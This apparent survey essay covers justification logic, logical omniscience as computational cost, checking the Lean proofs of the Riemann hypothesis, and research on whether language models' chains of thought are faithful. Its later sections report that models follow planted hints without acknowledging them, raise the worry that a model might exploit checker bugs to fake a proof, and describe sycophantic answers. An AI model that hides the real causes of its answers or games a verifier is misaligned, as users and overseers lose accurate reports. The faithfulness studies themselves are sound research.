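Artemov goes further in a survey from November 2026. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that PA can prove its own consistency after all, provided one states consistency as a series of claims, "derivation 0 does not prove 0 = 1", "derivation 1 does not prove 0 = 1" and so on. The proof consists of a procedure s that produces a proof of each claim, and a proof in PA that the procedure always works:

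∀x [s(x): "x is not a proof of 0 = 1"].

Given a derivation, the procedure works as follows:

1. It finds an upper limit on the complexity of the formulas in the derivation.
2. It constructs a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity. PA has no definition of truth for all its formulas, but it has one for each level.
3. It shows that the axioms in the derivation are true by this definition and that every step preserves truth.
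4. Since 0 = 1 is not true by this definition, the derivation cannot end with it.

PA still cannot prove the single statement "no x is a proof of 0 = 1". Deriving it from the formula above would require removing "s(x):" for all x at once, which requires implicit reflection. Artemov concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only proofs in which all the separate claims rely on one fixed, finite set of PA's axioms.

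Each individual claim is easy to check, since the last line of a derivation shows whether it ends in 0 = 1. The value must come from the general procedure, and a formal description of the procedure is not enough to establish its value. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) describes a procedure that satisfies the same kind of formula by a trick. It checks whether a derivation x proves 0 = 1, then writes out the check as a proof if x does not, or derives the desired claim from the contradiction if x does. The trick works for any axiom system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic, even an inconsistent one.

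Artemov discusses the same trick and answers that the procedure must come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency, and that the formal version only certifies that the argument uses no axioms beyond PA's. He adds that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also depends on an informal judgement about which formula really expresses consistency. This is fair, but it means the assurance comes from understanding the argument and not from the formula that PA proves. Grobner, who extends the genuine version to standard set theory, interprets the result more cautiously, as a level of proof between checking single cases and proving the general statement.

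According to Artemov, the result removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. It covers only derivations that a system already has, and does not let the system prove that all its future derivations will be free of contradiction. The method also fails for slightly stronger theories. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed that PA cannot prove the consistency of PA plus "PA is consistent" in this way, so an agent could not use it to prove that a successor with that extra axiom is consistent.

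### Closure over possible terms

Justification logic does not by itself avoid logical omniscience. Suppose t₁ justifies A₁, t₂ justifies A₂ and so on, and A₁, A₂, … together entail F. If the constant specification is axiomatically appropriate, one can build a term t from t₁, t₂, … such that t:F. This result, the lifting lemma, extends internalization to reasoning from premises. If "the agent believes F" means that some term justifies F, then the agent believes everything its beliefs entail. The contestant who has justifications for the rules of arithmetic also has a term for "8051 = 83 × 97".

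Fitting calls a model fully explanatory if every formula that is true in all the remaining worlds has a term. When internalization holds, the theorems of the logic are exactly the formulas that are true in every world of every such model. The semantics therefore also shows that the axioms never imply that an agent lacks a justification for something it implicitly believes.

However, the set of formulas that a single term justifies need not be closed under entailment. From r:(p→q) and d:p we get [r·d]:q, but not r:q or d:q. Even if A and B are equivalent, a term that justifies A need not justify B. An agent can avoid omniscience if it has only some of the possible terms, such as those it has built so far or those below a certain size. But the modeler has to add this restriction, because the axioms describe which terms are possible.

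In the parcel example, the formula [r·d]:q holds whether or not the assistant combines the two documents. The formula describes the evidence, so it is true of both the assistant that stays silent and the one that quotes 4.90 euros. Closure was false as a description of the assistant, but the assistant did have a justification for free shipping, and the term r·d identifies what it should have used.

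One could describe what the assistant has worked out by listing the terms it has formed and counting F as an explicit belief only if some term on the list justifies F. The result is a belief base with reasons attached. It also fits Bjerring and Skipper's logic of n steps, since forming r·d from r and d takes one application.

The formulas above are also limited to a single order, while a shop's rules apply to all orders. Artemov and Tatiana Yavorskaya have given axioms for one version of justification logic that includes "for all". But if the terms stand for proofs in arithmetic, no program can list all the valid principles.

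### What makes a term good evidence

The axioms allow a modeller to write r:(p→q) even if r stands for a page about returns that does not mention shipping. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, justification logic gives axioms for "t justifies F" but does not analyse what the relation is, just as Boolean logic gives axioms and truth tables for "or" without analysing it further. The modeller has to get the facts about which documents support which claims from elsewhere.

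The sum axioms also assume that adding evidence never undermines a justification. If the rule and the record justify free shipping, then so do the rule, the record and the old page together. This assumption is wrong for documents, though it holds for proofs because a second proof cannot invalidate the first. Some versions of the logic leave out sum, which removes the assumption but does not explain how new evidence can defeat old evidence.

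Some recent models address the quality of evidence, representing a piece of evidence as a set of possible situations instead of a term. In *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (2025), rational agents base their beliefs only on evidence that no other available evidence contradicts. Knowledge is correctly justified belief, and misleading evidence can defeat it. If the old page is available, it defeats the assistant's knowledge that the order ships free, even though the page is wrong.

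*Knowledge on a Budget* (2026) also accounts for the resources needed to find evidence. A belief is justified relative to one budget for finding support and another for finding counterevidence. The supporting evidence must be consistent with all the consistent evidence that can be found within the second budget. Suppose a quick search returns the rule and the record, and a longer one also returns the old page. Then the belief in free shipping is justified relative to a small budget for counterevidence, but not a larger one. This approach suits systems in which every search uses resources, and it makes explicit how thoroughly a system looked for evidence against its answer. However, sets of situations cannot distinguish equivalent claims or record how a conclusion was derived, so these models complement evidence terms rather than replace them.

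Other recent work changes what terms stand for. In Ghilezan and Padhiar (2026), in *Justification Logic of the Lambda Calculus*, they are programs. The logic has no constants, because it can form a term for an implication directly: if a justification x of A would give a justification t of B, then a program that turns x into t justifies A→B. This has a surprising consequence:

1. By the checker axiom, if x justifies A, then !x justifies x:A.
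2. So the program that turns x into !x justifies A → x:A.
3. By factivity, A → x:A is true.

Every true statement then has a variable as its justification. That is acceptable when terms track computation, but if they represented evidence, the assistant would have a justification for every truth about every order.

Marin, Padhiar and Shillito (2026), in *Intuitionistic Justification Logic, Semantically*, study a version of justification logic with a second kind of term, for possibility. One can read such a term as a model in which a claim is true, which shows that the claim is consistent. For the shop, it might be an order that satisfies all the documents and still ships free. Possibility needs its own terms here because the logic is intuitionistic, which is weaker than classical logic and does not allow "possibly A" to be defined as "not necessarily not A".

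Justification logic can also describe an agent that has good evidence for a claim but not the underlying reason. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that it knows something, such as a password, without revealing it. If KF means that the first party knows F, the second party has a justification s for KF but none for any claim of the form "t is the first party's reason for F". The shop's assistant is in a similar position if a billing service reports only that an order ships free. The assistant can cite the report, but it cannot tell the customer which rule applied or notice if the service used a rule the shop has since withdrawn.

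## Logical omniscience as a question of computational cost

If an agent has a justification for every axiom of logic, everything that follows from its beliefs has a justification term. Some of these terms are short, like r·d for free shipping, while others are too long for any computer to store. Artemov and Kuznets base a new account of logical omniscience on this difference. They accept that an agent can know theorems with long proofs, but they object to a logic whose formula for "F is known" is far shorter than any proof of F, because it attributes the result of a long calculation to the agent without accounting for the computation required.

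### The weak test and the strong test

Let A be a formula that means "F is known", such as □F or t:F, and let |A| be its length in symbols. The two tests compare |A| with the effort of proving F in the same logic.

- A logic passes the weak test if there is a polynomial P such that, whenever the logic proves A, F has a proof of size at most P(|A|).
- It passes the strong test if an algorithm can construct a proof of F from A in a number of steps that is at most a polynomial in |A|.

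Computer scientists usually treat polynomial growth, such as n² or 5n³, as feasible. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. The weak test requires only that a short proof exist, even if nobody could find it, while the strong test requires A to contain enough information to find one.

Both tests use the length of A because the length of F is a poor guide to the effort of proving it. Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, fits on one line, but mathematicians needed more than three centuries to prove it. Artemov and Kuznets contrast it with the Four Colour Theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. The proof checker Coq produced a formal term for a proof, from which a computer can restore and verify the proof, though a person probably can do neither. A knowledge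 claim that includes the whole term is long, which reflects the work needed to prove the theorem.

### Why □F is too short

The standard logics of knowledge fail both tests if two widely accepted conjectures about computation are true. Both concern families of yes-or-no questions, which computer scientists call problems. A problem is in P if some algorithm answers all its questions in polynomial time. It is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, the answer to "Does 8051 have a divisor between 2 and 90?" is yes, and 83 is a certificate because a single division confirms that it divides 8051. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" has such a certificate.

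The relevant problem is whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true however one assigns "true" and "false" to its basic statements. One assignment that makes the formula false is a certificate for "no", so the problem is in co-NP. It is also among the hardest problems in co-NP, because a program can quickly translate any other co-NP question into one about tautologies. A "yes" is difficult to certify. A formula with 100 basic statements has 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, far too many to list, and most computer scientists expect that no proof system gives every tautology a short proof. If one did, NP would equal co-NP.

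Now suppose that a standard logic of knowledge passes the weak test.

1. Take any tautology F. By necessitation the logic proves □F, which is only one symbol longer than F.
2. By the weak test, F has a proof of length at most P(|F| + 1).
3. A program can check this proof in polynomial time. The logic proves no formula of ordinary propositional logic that isn't a tautology, so the proof is a short certificate that F is one.
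4. Every tautology then has a short certificate, so NP = co-NP.

The strong test leads to an even less likely conclusion, that P equals NP, because one could use the algorithm to decide in polynomial time whether any propositional formula F is a tautology. One would run the algorithm on □F and check whether the output is a valid proof of F. If it is, F is a tautology, and if the algorithm fails or exceeds its time limit, F is not.

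The argument works for any method of proof, so giving the agent a cleverer one doesn't help. It also holds if proof size means the number of lines, however long each line is. The lines may then be too long to guess, but one can guess a plan that specifies which lines are axioms and which follow from which others by modus ponens. A standard procedure called unification then fills in the most general formulas that fit the plan, so a short plan is also a certificate.

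Weakening the necessitation rule doesn't help either. If the rule applies only to axioms, the agent starts out knowing only those and has to derive everything else. In S4, the standard logic of knowledge, this restriction leaves the theorems the same but makes the proofs longer. Artemov and Kuznets remark that this makes the agent more omniscient by their standard, since □F is as short as before but takes more reasoning to derive.

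### Writing the cost into the formula

The remedy is to make the knowledge claim longer when the proof is longer. The computer scientist Ho Ngoc Duc took a first step in a 2001 doctoral thesis. Duc added an operator ⟨F⟩, in which F stands for "future", so that ⟨F⟩□A means that the agent can come to know A with some effort. The distribution axiom becomes

□(A→B) → (□A → ⟨F⟩□B).

An agent that knows the shop's rule and the order record can work out that the order ships free, but it may not have done so yet. It may never do so, because nothing requires it to make the effort.

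This seems right about the shop's silent assistant, but the new operator is equally short however long the proof is, so it treats a winning strategy in chess like a drawing strategy in tic-tac-toe. Artemov and Kuznets show that claims of the form ⟨F⟩□A fail the weak test much as □A does. Duc's logic in effect has two notions of knowledge: plain □A, which avoids omniscience because it no longer requires the agent to reason at all, and ⟨F⟩□A, which brings back both the reasoning and the omniscience. Duc also proposed operators that carry a number of steps, but left their semantics unfinished and did not show whether an algorithm can decide what follows in the resulting logic.

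Artemov and Kuznets put the number of steps into the formula themselves. They write □ₙA for "the agent can know A in n steps". An axiom costs one step, and modus ponens adds one to the cost of its two premises:

□ₙ(A→B) → (□ₘA → □ₘ₊ₙ₊₁B).

The following derivation uses modus ponens three times, in lines 3, 5 and 7. Its first five lines contain the proof of p→p that illustrated the internalization theorem.

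| Line | Formula | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (p→((p→p)→p)) → ((p→(p→p))→(p→p)) | Axiom | 1 |
| 2 | p→((p→p)→p) | Axiom | 1 |
| 3 | (p→(p→p))→(p→p) | 1 and 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| 4 | p→(p→p) | Axiom | 1 |
| 5 | p→p | 3 and 4 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| 6 | (p→p)→(q→(p→p)) | Axiom | 1 |
| 7 | q→(p→p) | 6 and 5 | 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 |

The final subscript, 7, is also the number of lines in the derivation. In a suitable system, every provable claim □ₙA has a derivation of at most n lines. If n itself counts towards the length of the claim, that length is always at least the number of lines in such a derivation, so the logic passes the weak test.

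This result holds only if proof size is measured in lines and the index n counts as n symbols, as in tally marks. Artemov and Kuznets admit that counting lines is useless for actual computation, because a line can be any length. In decimal notation, a claim about a million-step proof would need only seven digits for its index, so the claim could again be far shorter than the proof.

A further refinement records the shape of the derivation. If • stands for any axiom, the derivation above has the shape

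• · ((• · •) · •),

which has four axioms and three uses of modus ponens. Someone who has this shape still has to guess which axiom goes where. With ten kinds of axiom there are 10⁴ possibilities for these four places, and for a hundred places there would be 10¹⁰⁰. But a correct guess leads quickly to a full proof, because unification supplies the formulas. This logic therefore passes the weak test even when proof size counts every symbol, as a real computer must.

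### Justification terms pass the strong test

Once the formula also names the axioms, nothing remains to guess. Let a be the constant for axioms of the form (X→(Y→Z)) → ((X→Y)→(X→Z)) and b the constant for axioms of the form X→(Y→X). The derivation becomes the justification term b·((a·b)·b), and a program can recover the proof of q→(p→p) as follows:

1. In a·b, the first part of a's pattern, X→(Y→Z), has to match b's pattern. This forces Z to be the same as X and leaves (X→Y)→(X→X).
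2. In (a·b)·b, X→Y has to match b's pattern again. This forces Y to have the form W→X and leaves X→X.
3. Applying b to this result leaves V→(X→X).
4. Comparison with q→(p→p) gives V = q and X = p. W can be any formula.

Each step has only one possible outcome, so the program never has to search. A logic whose knowledge claims have this form passes the strong test.

Sums make this harder because the term s+t justifies whatever s or t justifies. A program that reconstructs a proof has to choose between s and t, and a term with many sums allows exponentially many combinations of choices. Buss and Kuznets (2011), in *Lower Complexity Bounds in Justification Logic*, proved that a fast method is unlikely to exist. For each network, they construct a term and a formula such that the term justifies the formula exactly when some small set of points touches every link. Deciding whether such a set exists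 is one of the hardest problems in NP, so checking claims of the form t:F is also that hard in many justification logics. With sums, these logics still pass the weak test, but the earlier argument that they pass the strong one no longer applies.

The meaning of the constants is a second place where cost can hide. A constant specification can be an infinite list, and a short term that refers to it may depend on an unlimited amount of information. Artemov and Kuznets, in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, therefore write the necessary entries into the claim itself:

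(c₁:A₁ ∧ … ∧ cₖ:Aₖ) → t:F.

Claims of this kind pass the strong test even if t contains sums, because each constant stands for a few particular formulas instead of a pattern with infinitely many instances. A program can work through the term and list everything each part justifies. A sum joins two lists and an application doesn't make the list longer, so the lists stay short. With patterns, every pattern on one list may combine with every pattern on the other, so the lists can grow exponentially.

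| Form of the claim | What it adds | Result | Measure of proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| □A | Nothing | Fails both tests, unless NP = co-NP | Symbols or lines |
| ⟨F⟩□A | Some effort is necessary | Fails both tests, unless NP = co-NP | Lines |
| □ₙA | How many steps | Passes the weak test | Lines |
| [shape]A | How the steps fit together | Passes the weak test | Symbols |
| t:A, without sums | Which axioms to use | Passes the strong test | Largely irrelevant, since the test limits time |

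The way the positive results are proved makes them less surprising. To show that a justification logic passes the strong test, Artemov and Kuznets define a proof system in which the claim t:F itself counts as the proof of F. This is legitimate because a program can check t:F quickly, whereas nobody knows how to check □F quickly. Passing the strong test is therefore close to having knowledge claims that can be verified from their own text. This is a useful property of a logic's notation, but it doesn't show what an agent has worked out.

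The tests also don't measure how hard it is to discover a term, because they start from one that someone already has. Finding a term for a given F may be as hard as ever. The contestant who sees the equation 8051 = 83 × 97 can check it in seconds, but this quick check does not make the factors easier to find.

### An agent that lacks only resources

Artemov and Kuznets compare their agent to a correctly written program. It has all the relevant information and every subroutine it needs, cannot deceive itself, and fails to know something only when it runs out of time or memory. This description suits a chess program or a program that factors numbers, but it fits language models less well. GPT-5 wrote invalid steps in long proofs and rejected the same steps when asked about them separately, so a shortage of resources is at most part of the explanation. The shop's assistant that quotes 4.90 euros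 also missed a conclusion whose term, r·d, is about as short as a term can be.

The theory also covers only claims that hold without assumptions. If a logic proves "F is known", the tests require F to be a theorem too. "This order ships free" isn't a theorem, because it follows from the shop's rule and the order record, either of which could change. Artemov and Kuznets leave claims of the form "given these assumptions, F is known" to future work, and nearly everything the assistant tells customers has this form.

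The tests apply to a whole logic with its infinitely many claims, and they allow any polynomial, including n¹⁰⁰. They don't apply to a single theorem, for which one can only measure actual proofs.

### Two proofs of the Riemann hypothesis

One extreme case that can be measured is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. The zeros are closely connected with the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a program can check. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that it has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

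Five days later Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten version as *grh-lean*. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines and its more readable edition about 300,000, not counting comments. Both versions prove the same five theorems, including the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Rubinstein confirmed the original and the compact edition by computer, and found that the statements of the theorems were identical.

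In the notation of justification logic, t:F and s:F are both true, and t is about 230 times as long as s. The formula □F is the same for both. The tests therefore measure how much computation a particular proof takes, not how much the theorem requires, and the shortest possible proof may be much shorter than 76,000 lines.

Tidying the original had achieved far less than rewriting it. Volunteers cut the original from 17.5 to 13.7 million lines in about six days (Dehaye, 2026, *News from the front lines of AI disruption*). After the readable edition replaced it, they merged more than 2,000 further changes by the morning of 27 November, but the number of declarations the final theorem depends on fell by only 1.5%. Evidently, a term can be much longer than necessary and still contain little that anyone can simply delete.

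A weaker claim can have a longer proof. Earlier that month, another project had verified in Lean that the hypothesis holds for all zeros up to a height of 10⁸. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the project's figures of 240 million lines, or 66 million without comments and blank lines, and 240,000 hours of processor time. This bounded claim follows almost immediately from the full hypothesis. If s is a proof of the full hypothesis and c is a justification for "if the hypothesis holds, it holds up to 10⁸", then the term c·s proves the bounded claim in little more than 76,000 lines. An agent that knew only the bounded claim would need a much larger term for it than an agent that also knew the full hypothesis.

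### What a Lean proof leaves to the checker

Lines of Lean are only a rough measure of a justification term's size. Much of a Lean file consists of instructions for building a proof, which Lean runs to produce the full term. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that running the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. The compact edition takes one to two hours on an ordinary computer with 12 processor cores, if Lean's mathematical library Mathlib is already in place.

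The finished term is much larger than the instructions. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) exported the original to a 61.6-gigabyte file. The fastest independent program checked this file in 3 minutes and 15 seconds with 64 threads, and another took about 28 minutes with 80. A shorter description leaves the checker more work, as with the step count and the bare shape of a derivation.

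Lean proofs also differ from justification terms in two ways that affect their length. A Lean proof can name a lemma and reuse it by name. The terms of justification logic have no names for their parts, so a lemma used ten times has to appear ten times. If that lemma uses another one ten times, the second appears a hundred times, and the copies keep multiplying at each further level. Written as a single term without names, even the compact proof might be too long to store. The 76,000 lines of *grh-lean* also exclude Mathlib, which supplies thousands of files of earlier results. The proof's length therefore depends on the size of the library, and a larger library would make it shorter.

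The other difference is computation. A Lean proof can include a step that amounts to "run this calculation and see that the answer is yes". The step can be short even when the calculation is long, so no polynomial in the length of the proof limits the time needed to check it. When Sutherland ran a checker called lean4lean on the original proof, five of the 175,187 files exceeded its default limit on such calculations, but they passed after Sutherland raised the limit. The Coq proof of the Four Colour Theorem also depends heavily on calculations. So Artemov and Kuznets's own example is feasible in practice, but the strong test requires a guarantee of this for every proof, which neither Coq nor Lean provides.

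Whether a computation is feasible in practice depends on the machine. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A personal computer soon ran out of memory, and the mathematician could confirm that the same proof compiled only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

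### Who checks the checker

If !t, the evidence that t proves F, is the output of a checking program, it is only as reliable as that program. In 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs in such programs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes a brief surge of bugs found in Lean's own checker and in others. Some people worried that an AI model asked for a difficult proof might instead look for a bug to exploit. Breitner had not seen a model try this without being told to.

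One response is to use several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wanted a checker with its own proof of correctness. A first attempt justified every step of every Lean proof in set theory as it went, but this made it too slow. A later program, con-leche, comes with a general proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. It checked the Riemann proof in just over three minutes.

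The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) relies on both kinds of assurance. The proof that con-leche is correct assumes set theory. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable, and this one is modest because most mathematicians already rely on set theory.

### The statement that the proof proves

A checker can confirm that t proves the formal statement F, but not that F means what people think it means. *Xena* gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks correct: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

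A more common problem is that a proof is correct but proves a different statement from the intended one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of 290 theorems does not include a statement of the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main result. It has withdrawn three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

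For these manuscripts, the existence of a term t is less informative than the formula F after the colon. Readers need to check what F means, which takes work that the two tests leave out because they count the symbols of F but take its meaning as given. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is easy to check because it takes only a few lines in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before anyone had a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matches the definition in Mathlib exactly.

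Other statements take far more work to read. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and the company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of it. To understand the theorem's statement, a reader has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions, and *Xena* reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. This is reasonable evidence, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, but it is weaker than a proof.

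Understanding why the Riemann hypothesis is true is a separate task. Two days after the release, Rubinstein posted a 265-page working guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from thirteen claims stated in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. It still refers the reader to the Lean files for some of the argument.

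## Whether a model's stated reasons support its answer and explain it

People can rely on Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how Claude found it, because programs have checked every step. The reasons that language models give in ordinary language are harder to judge. Suppose the shop's assistant tells the customer that shipping is free because orders above 50 euros ship free and this order is for 62. The customer wants to know whether these reasons support the answer, which depends on the rule, the record and logic. The shop's owner may also want to know whether the assistant gave the answer for these reasons, which depends on what happened inside the model.

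The customer's message might have included the remark "my sister says it's free". If the assistant tends to agree with customers, it would have said the same about an order for 40 euros. Its stated reasons would still support the answer, but it would have given that answer because of the remark.

Epistemologists draw the same distinction for people. A juror may have heard conclusive evidence of guilt but believe the defendant is guilty only because of the defendant's accent. The juror has what philosophers call propositional justification, which is having good reasons for a claim, but lacks doxastic justification, which is believing the claim because of those reasons.

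A formula t:F records only propositional justification. Even a list of the terms the assistant has formed wouldn't show what it based its answer on, since it may have combined the rule and the record into r·d only after settling on "free".

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call a chain of thought faithful if it identifies the important causes of the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. They set four conditions:

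- Causal relevance: changing a step can change the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the written reasoning and not from something else, such as a hint.
- Completeness: the text mentions every critical cause.
- Soundness: the steps meet the standards of good reasoning.

Soundness fits poorly with the other conditions because it concerns whether the stated reasons support the answer. A model that reasons badly and accurately reports its reasoning has still explained its answer. Barez and colleagues accept this but still count soundness among the jointly necessary conditions.

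In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's stated reasons supported its answer very well but explained it poorly. The model added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method justifies 95, but the description leaves out part of how the model got there.

### Planting a hint

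Researchers can test whether a model's explanation gives the real cause of its answer by adding a hint to the question, seeing whether the answer changes to match it, and checking whether the explanation mentions the hint. In 2023 Miles Turpin and co-authors gave models example multiple-choice questions in which the right option was always in the same position. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. Their explanations did not mention the pattern.

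Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) gave six kinds of hint to models that write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

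Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to twelve models with public weights. It had four steps:

1. Ask the model each of 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changed to that option.
4. Have another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. Young also scored the same cases with a program that searched for keywords and passed unclear ones to a panel of three models.

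| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

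The two scores for the professor hint differ so much because the keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that mentions the professor's view but reaches the same option through its own argument can pass the keyword search and still fail Claude's check. In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young reports overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% for three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases.

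DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly an updated version of the model. A single faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints were used and how the answers were scored.

Chance may also have made the lowest figure too low. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so an answer that would have changed anyway could be counted as an effect of the hint. A sixth kind of hint, which only reordered the options, moved answers to the target in 186 cases, about 3% of the runs. If chance moved that many answers under the "earlier conversation" hint, the acknowledgement rate for the remaining cases could be about 50% instead of 35.5%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions,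 where a random change is unlikely to produce the hinted answer, and by keeping only questions the model gets right without the hint.

Newer commercial models also follow hints without mentioning them. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave three models 100 medical questions with hints towards wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 89% to 20% for Claude 4.1 Opus, from 91% to 26% for ChatGPT 5 and from 87% to 13% for Gemini Pro 2.5. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51 answers, and the other two models never did. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it acknowledged the hint.

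Users of a deployed system often see the final answer but not the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers that a hint had changed. In 55.4% of these cases, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither mentioned it. A user reading only the final answers would therefore have learned of the hint about a third of the time. Young suspects that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a simpler explanation is that a final answer is a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning.

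### Omissions and partial causes

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. An explanation can leave out a cause without giving a false one. A model computes along many paths at once, so any readable account has to leave some out.

They therefore looked at chains of thought that failed to mention a hint and asked whether the text still affected the answer. Let c be the reasoning that a model writes without the hint and cₕ the reasoning it writes with the hint. They measured how much each change raises the probability of the hinted answer:

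direct effect = P(question with hint, c) − P(question without hint, c)

indirect effect = P(question without hint, cₕ) − P(question without hint, c).

With a professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models in the main experiment. The hint influenced the reasoning, which in turn influenced the answer even when the hint was removed from the question.

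Something similar could happen in the shop. Suppose the order is for 40 euros and the sister's remark leads the assistant to write that "with the gift box, the total is above 50 euros". If this false step then leads the assistant to answer "free", the written reasoning is part of the cause of the answer, but it doesn't fully explain the answer because it leaves out the remark that led to the mistake.

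Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question. With 16 attempts, the probability that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model, but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. They take the rise as a sign that the chains of thought are incomplete. But a model that mentions a hint only 13% of the time has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts. A customer receives one answer, so the relevant rate for them is 13%. Zaman and Srivastava's stronger argument is that the probability hardly rose for other hints, which suggests that some influences are easier for models to put into words than others.

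Hints are also artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers have found unfaithful reasoning without hints, from the kind of contradictions that tests of closure look for. A model may answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", and give a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be faulty, and a general preference for "yes" would explain both answers better than either argument.

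### Altering the written reasoning

Researchers can also keep the question the same and change the model's reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. One cuts the reasoning short or removes a step to see whether the model needs what was removed. The other inserts an error to see whether the model follows its reasoning even when that reasoning is wrong.

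Much of the reasoning that models write on easy questions is not necessary for their answers, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) calls such reasoning decorative. The paper measured how often a single step was necessary for the answer in 16 models. On school mathematics problems, the figure was 88% for o4-mini and 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was at most 15% on each of six tasks, although the model answered 86% to 96% of the questions correctly.

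A step can contribute to an answer without being necessary, so getting the same answer after deleting the step doesn't show that the model didn't use it. Suppose the shop's assistant has both the rule and a colleague's note saying that this order ships free. Deleting either leaves the answer unchanged, though the assistant may have relied on both. Philosophers who define basing by whether a person would still hold the belief without the reason face the same problem. Barez and colleagues describe it in language models, where a second route to the answer can take over when researchers block the first. For example, a capable model asked for the square root of 144 will still answer 12 after someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12".

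A probe can show when a model has settled on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from the models' activations partway through a chain of thought, and compared them with another model that read only the text so far. On a broad set of questions that mostly test recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the other model could tell it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the text-reading model both began near chance and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1. So the same model may already have its answer when it starts writing on one question, but work towards an answer as it writes on another.
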